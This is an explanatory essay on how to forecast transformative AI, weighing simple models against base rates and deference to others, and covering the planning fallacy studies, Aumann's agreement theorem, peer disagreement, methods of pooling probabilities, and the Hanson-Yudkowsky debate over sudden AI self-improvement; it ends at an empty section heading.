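# Simple models or deference to others: how to forecast transformative technology

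## What are the two approaches, and why do they conflict over new technology?

Forecasters of transformative technology try to estimate when a technology with no close precedent will arrive and what effects it will have. Much of the debate is about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One broad approach is to reason from a simple model or theory of how the technology works. The other is to distrust one's own reasoning and give more weight to base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and other people's judgment.

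Suppose someone in 2020 asks a forecaster when AI will do most human work. She could take a steadily growing quantity, such as the computation developers use to train their largest systems, and extend the trend until it reaches a level she thinks is sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a similar forecast that year. The forecaster could instead start from a theory of what intelligence is and ask what present systems lack. She could ignore the technology, look up how earlier predictions of human-level AI turned out, and adjust for the usual error. Or she could find a survey of AI researchers and use their median answer. The four answers may well be decades apart, and she can't run a quick experiment to find out which one to use.

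A single year is a poor form for her answer because she is unsure. She can instead give a set of *credences*, the probabilities she assigns to claims. For example, she might assign 20% to the year coming before 2035 and 50% to it coming before 2055. She faces the same choice of method if the question is about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The record is even less help there, because it contains no cases of human extinction to count.

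### Inside and outside views

In 1979, in work on why people misjudge how long their projects will take, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between information about the task itself and information about how long similar tasks took. A forecast based on the particulars and causes of the case at hand is now called an *inside view*, and one based on how similar past cases turned out is an *outside view*. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar are her *reference class*.

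An inside view can be simple. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power ignores nearly everything else about AI research, including the people, the money and the ideas. This is a *predictive abstraction*, a simplified description that keeps only a few features of a situation and is used to predict cases not yet seen. Trend lines have features of both views. Extending a line through past cases resembles the outside view, but the forecaster also makes claims about causes by choosing this quantity over others and believing that enough of it will yield a machine that can do most jobs.

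### The planning studies

Much of the outside view's reputation rests on experiments on students with deadlines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two of the best known in his post *Planning Fallacy*. In the first, researchers asked one group to plan in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the extra detail had made the forecast worse. In the second study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before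 the deadline, which would have been an accurate forecast.

This is the *planning fallacy*, the habit of believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis for their best estimate of when they would submit it. Those who went on to submit had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could. In a second study, students took 10.7 days to finish school projects that they had expected to finish in 5.8, though they had said they were 74% certain of meeting the date.

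To find out why, the three psychologists had students think aloud while predicting. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for the project. Only 3% concerned things that might go wrong, and 7% past experience. So in a fourth study they tried to get students to consider their past experience. They gave 123 students an hour-long computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. Some students predicted their finishing time without any prompt. Others first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. A third group did the same and then wrote a scenario, based on that experience, in which they finished this assignment at their usual time.

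| Before predicting, the student... | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| had no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past had little effect on its own. Linking it to the present task removed the optimism, and people who cite the study for the outside view usually have this result in mind. But the errors were no smaller, as the last column shows. Students in the third group guessed too late about as often as too early, while the others mostly guessed too early. The third group's guesses were also no better at distinguishing students who would finish sooner from those who would finish later.

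The students remembered finishing such assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline, so a student with two weeks who relied only on that record would have predicted day 12.7. Students with that deadline in fact predicted day 7.9, on average across the three groups, and finished on day 9.1. Their own guess was 1.2 days too early, while the base rate would have been 3.6 days too late. Buehler and colleagues also note that students who relied on their history alone would have been far too pessimistic. Perhaps an hour's tutorial was easier than the assignments the students had in mind. If so, the reference class was slightly wrong even among short pieces of coursework with fixed deadlines.

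The outside view is still useful when planners have similar past projects to look at, as subway planners do. On the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Buehler recommends reference class forecasting, in which planners list similar past projects, plot how long each one took, and compare the new project with the whole spread. He reports that this has improved forecasts for large construction projects.

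That evidence depends on the task being familiar. A student has written dozens of similar essays, learns within weeks whether a prediction was right, and tends to be too optimistic, so moving the date back nearly always improves the forecast. Yudkowsky recommends the outside view in *Planning Fallacy* for this sort of task, where the new project broadly resembles earlier ones, though much of his later writing attacks its overuse. No one has built transformative AI before, and it isn't obvious which way a forecaster should expect to err. Someone building the technology may predict too early a date, as the students do, while someone whose profession it threatens may predict one that is too late.

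### Models against base rates, oneself against others

Choosing between a model and a base rate also raises the question of how far to trust one's own judgment. *Modest epistemology* is the view that one should give one's own reasoning little more weight than the views of other informed people and the record of similar cases. The software developer Hal Finney held a strong version, that one should follow the majority opinion by default on most subjects and depart from it only for good and convincing reasons. Yudkowsky quotes Finney in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book against modesty, as the extreme case of an attitude he thinks many people hold in milder form.

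The definition of modesty contains two pieces of advice, and people often treat them as one. abramdemski and Ravid, in *Modest Epistemology*, an entry in the wiki of the LessWrong and Alignment Forum websites, first define it as moving one's opinion towards the average opinion. They then restate it as trusting outside views over inside views. But these are answers to separate questions. Whether to forecast from a model or from a base rate is a question about method. Whether to trust oneself or other people is a question about whose use of the method to believe. All four combinations occur:

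| | Trusts own judgment | Defers to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Model or theory** | Builds a model of computing growth and keeps its date, whatever the experts think | Builds nothing, and adopts the date from a specialist's model |
| **Base rate** | Rejects an expert consensus because earlier AI predictions failed | Adopts the median of forecasters who work from past cases |

People forget the lower left corner, which combines an outside view with a lack of modesty. An example is a lone contrarian who tells a room full of AI researchers that such predictions have always been wrong. The person in the upper right corner is modest but ends up with a forecast based entirely on theory.

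Yudkowsky's own leading example of immodest reasoning also involves deference. For "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", his report about AI that improves itself, he needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy grows. In a draft he declined to use Japan, because he believed that its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could claim to know. The modest reply would be that experienced economists govern the Bank of Japan, and that an amateur who thinks he has caught them in an obvious mistake has more probably made one. Yudkowsky explains in *Inadequate Equilibria* that he had taken the criticism from economists he had read and decided to trust. He was deferring to people with a model, but he used his own judgment to choose them. John had seen earlier contrarian claims by Yudkowsky turn out badly wrong, which gave him a small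 reference class for judging this one, but he told Yudkowsky that he rejects modest arguments as a genre.

The two questions are easy to confuse because both begin in self-doubt, and a person who has learned that her plans always run late has some reason to doubt other opinions she forms alone. But the planning studies support only one of the remedies. The students who lost their optimism did so by consulting their own history, without asking anyone else. In a fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long the students would take. The observers used past experience more than the students had, but they erred in the opposite direction and overestimated the time.

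When deciding how much to defer to others, it helps to distinguish a forecaster's *independent impression*, the credence she reaches from her own reading of the evidence, from her *all-things-considered credence*, which also takes into account what others believe. Suppose that in 2020 her independent impression is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2040. She then learns that a group of well-informed people put the chance at 20%. If she gives their figure three times the weight of her own, her all-things-considered credence is 30% (¼ × 60% + ¾ × 20%). Under Finney's default, she would move most of the way to 20% if the group represents the majority. If she saw no reason to defer, she would stay at 60%. The arithmetic is the same whether she reached her original 60% using a model or a base rate.

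If she loses track of which number is which, she may tell a colleague "30%" without explaining that it already reflects the group's 20%. If he then treats the two figures as separate evidence, he counts the group twice. When this happens across a whole field, a few original opinions can look like a broad consensus.

### Why new technology makes it worse

People forecasting essays and subways seldom face a hard choice between the two methods. They can make a plan, check it against the record of similar projects, and adjust it. Buehler and colleagues think people should use both kinds of information in most cases. Transformative AI has no record of its own, so forecasters have to use the record of something else, and they disagree about what. One counts past predictions about AI, another counts past inventions that spread through the whole economy, and a third looks at the few occasions when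 economic growth sped up. Each can call the result the outside view, but they arrive at different dates. Forecasters call the resulting stalemate *reference class tennis*. To resolve it, they have to argue about which similarities matter and why, which requires the reasoning about causes that the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

The modeller is in no better position. A well-tested theory can handle a case without precedent. Engineers could plot a course to the moon before any rocket had flown there because they used mechanics that people had checked against planets, tides and cannonballs for centuries. No theory of intelligence has been tested in a similar way, and a forecaster with an unchecked model and a free choice of assumptions can convince herself of almost any year.

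Deference has the same shortage of feedback. Yudkowsky himself defers to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares, where professionals earn fortunes for spotting errors and find out quickly when they are wrong. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when a one-time event will happen. Both approaches became trusted through their use on problems that repeat, so when a technology is new, each side can point to a real gap in the other's track record. This, more than temperament, seems to be why the argument has lasted.

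The dispute dates back to at least late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. They also disagreed about which abstractions to trust. abramdemski and Ravid describe Hanson as favoring modesty and the outside view, and Yudkowsky as opposing both. Yudkowsky made his general case in *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017. In 2021 he discussed the subject again in a series of conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who pressed him on what a theory must predict before anyone should rely on it. By 2025 and 2026 the dispute was about failed AI timelines and which forecasting approach those failures were evidence against.

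## Should disagreement with informed people change your forecast?

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 60%. An equally careful colleague who has read the same papers puts it at 5%. At least one of them has probably misjudged the papers badly, and she has no obvious reason to think it was him. People who favor modesty say she should move a long way towards his figure. Their most formal argument is a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976.

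### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that two people must have equal credences, even if they have learned quite different things, when they meet three conditions. Both are ideal Bayesians, who assign probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability whenever they learn something. They have a *common prior*, so they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. And their credences are *common knowledge*: each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

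In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain the theorem with a story about two witnesses. John and Mary each see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. They tell each other their opinions, revise them, and repeat this until neither opinion changes. Suppose John's credence that the car was a Ford is now x, Mary's is y, and both numbers are common knowledge.

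Let C be the set of all possible situations in which these two numbers would be common knowledge. John's information divides C into smaller sets C₁, C₂ and so on, and he knows which of them he is in. His credence must be x in every one of them, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge that it is x. The probability of a Ford across the whole of C is a weighted average of its probabilities in the smaller sets, and an average of many x's is x:

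P(Ford | C) = Σ P(Cᵢ | C) × P(Ford | Cᵢ) = x

Mary's information divides C differently, but the same steps give P(Ford | C) = y. With a common prior, John and Mary have the same P(Ford | C), so x = y.

People who take each other's forecasts into account needn't end up at the average of those forecasts. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives an example from Hal Finney in which two coins have both landed heads. You see only the first coin, and another person sees only the second. Each of you says that the chance of two heads is ½. Anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. So once you hear each other's answers, you can both conclude that the chance is 1, whereas averaging would have left you at ½.

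Real people aren't ideal Bayesians and never have perfect common knowledge, but Cowen and Hanson review later results that weaken these conditions. If John and Mary are only fairly sure that they have understood each other, their credences can still differ only a little. This holds even if they have many biases, provided that some part of each mind treats the rest as a source of unreliable reports. Mary should also never be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given him. If she can, he isn't making full use of what she told him. In practice people can predict this easily, because the other person usually moves back towards his original estimate.

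The assumption of a common prior is much harder to drop. Cowen and Hanson think most real disagreement comes from chance influences on belief, combined with each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. People object to such self-regard in others, so Cowen and Hanson tentatively call typical disagreement dishonest. They mean that people break a standard they hold others to, usually without noticing.

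A forecaster could still argue that she and her colleague disagree only because they started from different priors. Hanson answered this with the idea of a *pre-prior*, a person's beliefs about how she and others came to have their priors. Suppose the forecaster learns that she is more hopeful about technology than her brother only because they inherited different genes. Those genes carried no information about AI, so she has no reason to think her prior is more accurate than his. Hanson proved that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Training is a harder case than genes because it can provide evidence. An engineer may say that ten years of building AI systems made her hopeful, in which case she and her colleague are disagreeing about evidence again.

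Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the mathematics. He argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that ideal Bayesians agree as a by-product of seeking the truth and treating each other's opinions as evidence. He also describes a disagreement in which he thinks the theorem's conditions roughly held. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort already spent). She wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. He wanted a careful script, which took two months to write and failed when a group leader tried it. She had heard and understood his reasons before she disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking clearly. He has hesitated to disagree with her since. He says an outsider going by reputation would have backed him.

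### Equal weight, and Kelly's objection

Philosophers call this problem *peer disagreement*. *Epistemic peers* are people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right about equally often in the past, but this time one gets $43 a share and the other gets $45, so neither should stay confident in her answer. On the *equal-weight view*, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as her own.

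Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, takes this view further than most. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have shared all their reasons about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver, an outsider who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, because he has no reason to favor either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they know everything Oliver knows, and Adam's opinion isn't made more accurate by being his own.

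Lewis argues that Adam can average without throwing away what he knows about leaves, because that knowledge already went into his 80%. If Adam leans towards his own side of the average because of it, he counts it twice. Lewis also points out that averaging reduces error. If people's errors are independent and centered on the truth, averaging their guesses cuts the typical error by a factor equal to the square root of the group's size. The average of ten people's guesses is then about three times as accurate as one person's guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. When other people know much more than Adam does, Lewis thinks Adam should give his own estimate almost no weight.

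Thomas Kelly objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight ignores the evidence they started with. Suppose the papers on AI really support a credence of about 10%. One reader arrives at 10%, while another misreads the papers and arrives at 70%. Under equal weight, both should move to 40%, even though the first reader judged the evidence correctly. The result is even odder if both misread the papers, one arriving at 70% and the other at 80%. They should then settle on 75%, although nothing in the papers supports it. Kelly concludes that a peer's disagreement is additional evidence, to be weighed along with the papers.

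Defenders of equal weight reply that misreading a paper feels the same as reading it well, so no one can follow the advice to "trust the evidence if you read it correctly". This seems right for overall judgments, such as how much a trend in computing power matters, but it is less convincing for mistakes that someone can find. Christensen's diners can check their sums with a calculator. Similarly, if the colleague at 5% has misplaced a decimal point in a growth rate, the two forecasters should correct it before they average their forecasts.

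Lewis suspects that many of his critics are defending a right to keep one's opinion rather than claiming that people who do so are more accurate. For instance, Pritchard (2018) argues in *Intellectual humility and the epistemology of disagreement* that a person can be intellectually humble without moving towards the view of a peer who disagrees. That may well be true, but forecasters care about accuracy, and intellectual humility doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

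Few people accept Lewis's strong version of modesty, even among epistemologists, the philosophers who specialize in such questions. A modest person should apparently defer to these philosophers and be less modest. Lewis admits he has no full answer to this problem. He proposes being modest about everything except the rules of modesty, and notes that many other theories also have problems when applied to themselves.

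### How to combine the numbers

Even if both forecasters accept equal weight, they still have to choose how to combine their probabilities. The average of 60% and 5% is 32.5%. They could instead combine the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster's 60% is odds of 1.5, and her colleague's 5% is odds of about 0.053. The *geometric mean* of these odds, the square root of their product, is about 0.28, which is a probability of 22%.

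Both methods treat the two people equally, and each has an advantage. If a new result should double everyone's odds, the geometric mean gives 36% whether the forecasters pool first and then update, or update first and then pool. The plain average gives 49% if they pool first and 42% if they update first. But the plain average works better when there are several possible dates, because its probabilities still add up to 100%. If the forecaster gives 60% to the years before 2040, 20% to the 2040s and 20% to later or never, while her colleague gives 5%, 5% and 90%, taking the geometric mean of the odds for each period separately gives 22%, 10% and 60%. These add up to only 92%, so someone would have to rescale them. Lewis says in a footnote that plain averaging doesn't quite work, and leaves the exact rule for later.

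Shared sources make a larger difference. Suppose nine colleagues all got their 5% forecast from the same report. If the forecaster counts them as nine separate opinions alongside her own, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 7%. If she counts the report once, it gives 22%.

| How she counts the nine colleagues | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| As nine opinions | 10.5% | 7% |
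| As one opinion | 32.5% | 22% |

The right count may lie in between, since each colleague might have checked the report before accepting it. A standard statistical formula treats n people whose errors have a correlation of r with one another as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With nine people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 people. If she gives the group 1.8 times her own weight, her forecast becomes about 15%. To choose the correlation, though, she needs to know who read what and how closely they checked it.

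A forecaster should sometimes end up outside the range of her own and others' forecasts. Suppose that she and a colleague both start at 50%, each see an independent piece of evidence, and both arrive at 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. Someone who had seen both would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice and reach 84%, while any average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

Modesty therefore allows a range of forecasts. The forecaster in the table can fully accept equal weight and still report anything from 7% to 32.5%, depending on how she averages and how she counts the people who disagree with her. She has to use her own judgment for both, and how she counts depends on where the opinions came from.

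Lewis acknowledges that deferring to others can count the same opinion twice. In his example, Adam's credence is 80%, and Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing it. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, then averages all three figures and gets 60%. He should have got 53%, the average of their independent impressions, but he counted Adam's opinion twice, once directly and once through Beatrice. To avoid this, Lewis recommends that people publish their independent impressions and mostly keep their all-things-considered credences to themselves. This also answers the worry that people who defer rely on others to do original work, and that a field in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. A forecaster can build a model that disagrees with the consensus, argue for it in public, and still bet on the consensus.

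### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

The modest forecaster has to decide whom to compare herself with, and Yudkowsky thinks this requires the private judgment she was trying to avoid. He argues this in "Hero Licensing", a dialogue published with *Inadequate Equilibria* and set in 2010, when he is about to write a Harry Potter novel and post it online. A visitor from the future describes the book becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site, and asks how likely that level of success is. Yudkowsky says 10%.

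A critic called Pat Modesto puts the chance at 0.1% and calls that generous. Pat assumes that about 5,000 of the stories are serious competition and that Yudkowsky could reach the top tenth of those, which makes him one of 500. Pat then lowers the chance to one in 1,000 to account for other websites. Yudkowsky answers that the number of rivals hardly matters to someone who has read the best of them and can judge their quality. Pat next splits success into stages and multiplies their probabilities, 80% × 50% × 25% × 50%, to get 5%. Yudkowsky objects that the stages aren't independent, that a project can succeed even if some stages go badly, and that a critic can make any project look hopeless by adding more stages.

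Pat had conceded that Yudkowsky might contribute to AI alignment (the problem of getting advanced AI to do what its makers intend), because hardly anyone was working on it. A second critic, Maude, finds this absurd. She counts everyone in machine learning as a competitor, so she considers alignment much harder than fan fiction. Both critics use the outside view, but they disagree about which task is harder because they choose different reference classes. A forecaster who compares herself with "people who study AI" has the same problem, since that group could contain fifty people or a hundred thousand.

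The dialogue is weaker as evidence that Yudkowsky can beat such estimates. He wrote it after the novel had succeeded, so the 10% isn't a recorded forecast, and one success that he picked himself is little evidence of how often such hopes come true. Lewis thinks well-regarded contrarians, like venture capitalists, make bold guesses that are right more often than chance would predict but still usually wrong. When such a person attacks a consensus, Lewis would become somewhat less confident in the consensus and look into the matter, but he wouldn't switch sides.

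Peter McCluskey, in his *Book review* of *Inadequate Equilibria*, accepts some of the complaint about misused outside views but thinks Yudkowsky goes too far. Yudkowsky says that the outside view fails in novel situations, where there may be no similar cases. McCluskey relies on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, search for comparison classes even when an event seems unique. Tetlock advises balancing the inside and outside views, and McCluskey expects him to know more about this than Yudkowsky does. Tetlock's advice seems better for a forecaster who can find and compare several imperfect classes, though she still has to judge how imperfect each one is.

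Yudkowsky's second complaint is that modesty restrains the wrong people, those careful enough to follow it. Its defenders often ask what would stop a crackpot from claiming, as Yudkowsky does, to reason better than the experts. He replies that nothing would, because a crackpot will either ignore the rule or satisfy it by deferring to experts of his own choosing, as a believer can defer to his favorite priests.

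Averaging can go wrong when it is repeated. Suppose the forecaster at 60% never moves, and each year her modest colleague averages his current figure with hers. He goes from 5% to 32.5%, then 46%, then 53%, though neither has learned anything about AI. Lewis's separation of the two kinds of credence would prevent this, because the colleague would keep his own 5% on record, average from there each time, and stay at 32.5%. He would still have moved 27.5 points while she hadn't moved at all, so a group's opinion can shift towards that of its most stubborn member.

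Yudkowsky thinks modesty rests on the rule that you should judge your reliability only by the broad class you belong to, such as people who think their reasoning is above average, and ignore anything that sets you apart within it. He argues that by this rule you should be only about 67% confident that you are awake now, because people often believe they are awake while dreaming. He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. When he put this to a man defending a version of modesty, the man answered "just no", which Yudkowsky took as an admission that people may sometimes trust their own reasoning against a majority.

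Lewis never defends the rule about broad classes. He would give more weight to people who are better informed or have better records, and he wants anyone who departs from the experts to answer "How are you better?" On the question about God, his credence is about 10%. He discounts the world's believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he gives heavy weight to the fact that intelligent and informed people tend to be atheists. But he won't go much lower, because some very thoughtful people believe. This is consistent, but he had to choose how much weight to give each group, and someone else could choose different weights and get 1% or 40%. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, another response to the book, agrees with Yudkowsky that people should decide case by case how far to trust experts, but finds this fairly obvious. Its writer has never encountered the extreme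 modesty that Yudkowsky attacks.

McCluskey suspects there are useful ways to make overconfident people more modest, though he admits it isn't easy. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offers much evidence on this.

### When can an outsider beat the experts?

Yudkowsky bases his test for when to defer on the economics of share prices, which he does defer to. A market is *efficient* relative to you if you can't predict which way its prices will move on average. Markets for heavily traded shares are efficient in this sense because professionals who notice an overpriced share will short-sell it (bet on its price falling) until the price is right.

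Houses are different because nobody can short-sell an individual house. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 10,000 houses are for sale. Twenty thousand fools think that prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers know that this is wrong. The managers can refuse to buy, but they can't push prices down, so the fools bid against one another and prices stay too high. He calls such a market *inexploitable* because an outsider may see the mistake but can't profit from it. Someone soon buys any house that is too cheap, so the outsider should expect to find many overpriced houses and few bargains.

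Yudkowsky then applies the idea to institutions that don't set prices. A field is *adequate* at some goal if its members have already taken the easy opportunities to achieve it. Suppose that hanging 130 bright bulbs around an apartment would cure cases of winter depression that the standard light box doesn't help. Would someone already have tested this? He describes a simplified academic world in which researchers want citations and their funders want prestige. In that world, a cheap cure that brings neither can go untested for years. An altruistic researcher couldn't fix this alone, because she would also need an altruistic funder.

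| What an outsider notices | What stops the mistake from lasting | Should she expect to find such mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| A heavily traded share at the wrong price | Professionals trade until the price is right | No |
| A house that is too cheap | Someone buys it | Rarely |
| A house that is too expensive | Nothing, since nobody can bet against it | Yes |
| A cheap treatment that nobody has tested | Nothing, if testing it brings no citations or prestige | Yes |

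This is more useful than a general instruction to trust or distrust experts, because the outsider can ask who would gain from correcting the mistake and whether those people can act. Yudkowsky also sees that people can easily abuse this approach. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that building such a picture of a broken system is dangerous, and he wants people to look for signs that they can't do better before they assume that they can.

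Lewis's main reply is that bad incentives rarely make experts worse than an amateur. A drug company wants evidence for its product whether or not the product works, but that evidence is easier to get when it does. An outsider has to show that the experts are biased, that she doesn't share the bias, and that it outweighs what they know. Even then, there may be a better group of experts. Most public health experts know little about nicotine apart from smoking, but some specialists know more, and an amateur would have to outdo them as well.

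Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan, his best-known example of beating the experts, is also in dispute. He claimed that the bank's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The post *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that he got the case wrong, and that this undermines a key point of the book. Some readers concluded that Japan never really adopted the policy he favored, in which case his claim hasn't been tested. His general argument about incentives could still be right, since central bankers don't get rich when their country's economy grows. But the book has few other examples of an outsider being proved right against experts.

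It also matters whether the outsider wants to act or to state a probability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, writes that the book is about when someone may act as if she knows better than the leading experts. A person with winter depression can act that way by trying the bulbs even if she thinks they will probably fail, because they cost little and she will know within weeks whether they work. Those are good reasons to try the bulbs but not to expect them to work, and a forecaster has to say how likely she thinks something is.

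### A field with no settled experts

Lewis considers a case close to AI forecasting. In the early 1940s, someone asks whether there will soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than any that exist. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, would have said yes. The modest person has to decide whether the question is about explosives or about physics, and she can't do that well without knowing something about nuclear fission.

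Lewis suggests ways to judge between the explosives experts and the physicists without studying much physics. A forecaster could ask whether any explosives experts had talked to the physicists and changed their minds, or whether a third party with access to both groups had chosen between them, as the American and German governments did. For other cases, Lewis suggests working out for oneself which questions matter, then deferring to the specialists on each. For example, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration needed to reach space but disagreed about whether anyone could produce it, and astronomers had no special knowledge of that. He grants that this begins to look like the inside view. Where a field is so divided that nobody can tell which side has better access to the truth, he thinks a modest person should be very unsure.

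Machine-learning researchers, economists who study growth, and people with good forecasting records could all be considered experts on when transformative AI will arrive, but none of them has watched such a technology arrive. The restaurant case worked because the friends had divided many bills before and knew that they were equally reliable. *Epistemic modesty (2017)*, which reaches conclusions close to Lewis's, starts from someone who is as intelligent, rational and well informed as you are and shares your prior. Two AI forecasters can't easily check any of this about each other. They usually disagree about related questions too, such as whether present methods can lead to general intelligence at all. Elga noticed the same thing about moral disputes like abortion, where each side rejects so many of the other's related opinions that it never counted the other side as peers. By that reasoning,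 equal weight would hardly ever apply to AI timelines. But the same reasoning would also let each camp dismiss the other for disagreeing with it, a habit that Cowen and Hanson complained about.

Yudkowsky's test gives a clearer answer about AI experts, whose agreement deserves much less trust than the price of a share. A mistaken consensus about AI in 2060 could last for decades, because a researcher who thinks her field's median date is wrong by twenty years gains little by being right and may retire before anyone can check. She could buy shares in chip makers, but those pay out on chip sales, whether or not AI ever does most human work. An outsider's own date is no better tested, since she would wait just as long to learn that it was wrong.

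The lack of feedback also weakens Yudkowsky's grounds for trusting his own probabilities. In "Hero Licensing" he explains that he learns how far to trust his hunches by giving odds on many questions he can soon check. For example, he was right when he gave 3 to 1 odds that some strange notes on a whiteboard were about a computer game, and wrong when he gave 5 to 1 odds against two television characters having sex. But a forecaster who is good at short-range bets may not be good at long-range ones, and her colleague at 5% may have an equally good short-range record.

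## Which simple models can be trusted in a situation without precedent?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about an event that neither could practice predicting. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and some later exchanges. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-programmed AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

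Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Aumann's theorem, and Yudkowsky remarked that they weren't supposed to be able to disagree like this. They looked for the source of the disagreement, and Hanson thought it lay in the abstractions each of them used. He relied on ideas that economists had developed to study growth, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas of his own that few others had adopted.

### Tested abstractions and underlying causes

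Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not take over any industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

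Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling. In his post "The Weak Inside View", he said he would calculate the answer when every part of a problem behaves predictably, as with a moon rocket, and use the outside view, which relies on past cases, for familiar projects such as student essays. He thought the outside view fails when the underlying causes change, and ends in reference class tennis. He would then use a *weak inside view*, in which a forecaster thinks through the causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the argument is heavily one-sided.

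Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he was happy for someone to extend the trend to 2015. But human engineers produce the trend, so we can learn little from its history about what would happen if minds running a million times faster did the engineering. He was willing to say that progress would then speed up, but not by how much, or that it would still follow an exponential curve.

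Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that every way of thinking about a thing leaves out most of its details. A hammer's color and texture help you decide whether it would look good on a wall, but to work out how hard it hits, you need its length and the mass of its head instead. So he saw no point in calling some features deep and others superficial. He thought a forecaster should ask which abstraction suits the purpose, and he preferred abstractions with a record of use. In a comment on Yudkowsky's next post, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Hanson wrote that thousands of researchers had spent decades vetting the abstractions of growth economics.

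In that post Yudkowsky asked how anyone decides which things to group together. Hanson had used the word "singularity" for the rise of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky thought that grouping them was nearly all of Hanson's argument. Hanson had also said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin ten-foot pin has little of either but still won't fit in the box, which you notice when you picture yourself packing it. He concluded that people choose their abstractions by reasoning about causes, even when they then use those abstractions to take an outside view.

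The pin example is a good objection to anyone who applies a tested abstraction without checking that it fits. It gives less support to the weak inside view, because Yudkowsky had no theory of intelligence as well tested as the physics behind the moon rocket. He also admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which a trend and a weak inside view had conflicted and one could see which did better.

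He gave an example in which every trend would have failed. For nine billion years, he wrote, nothing in the universe copied itself, and then a molecule did. Nobody extending earlier trends could have predicted squirrels. But he doubted that he would have predicted them without hindsight either, since he might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop there. The example shows that trends can fail at such moments, but it gives little reason to think reasoning from causes would have succeeded.

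### Hanson's growth modes

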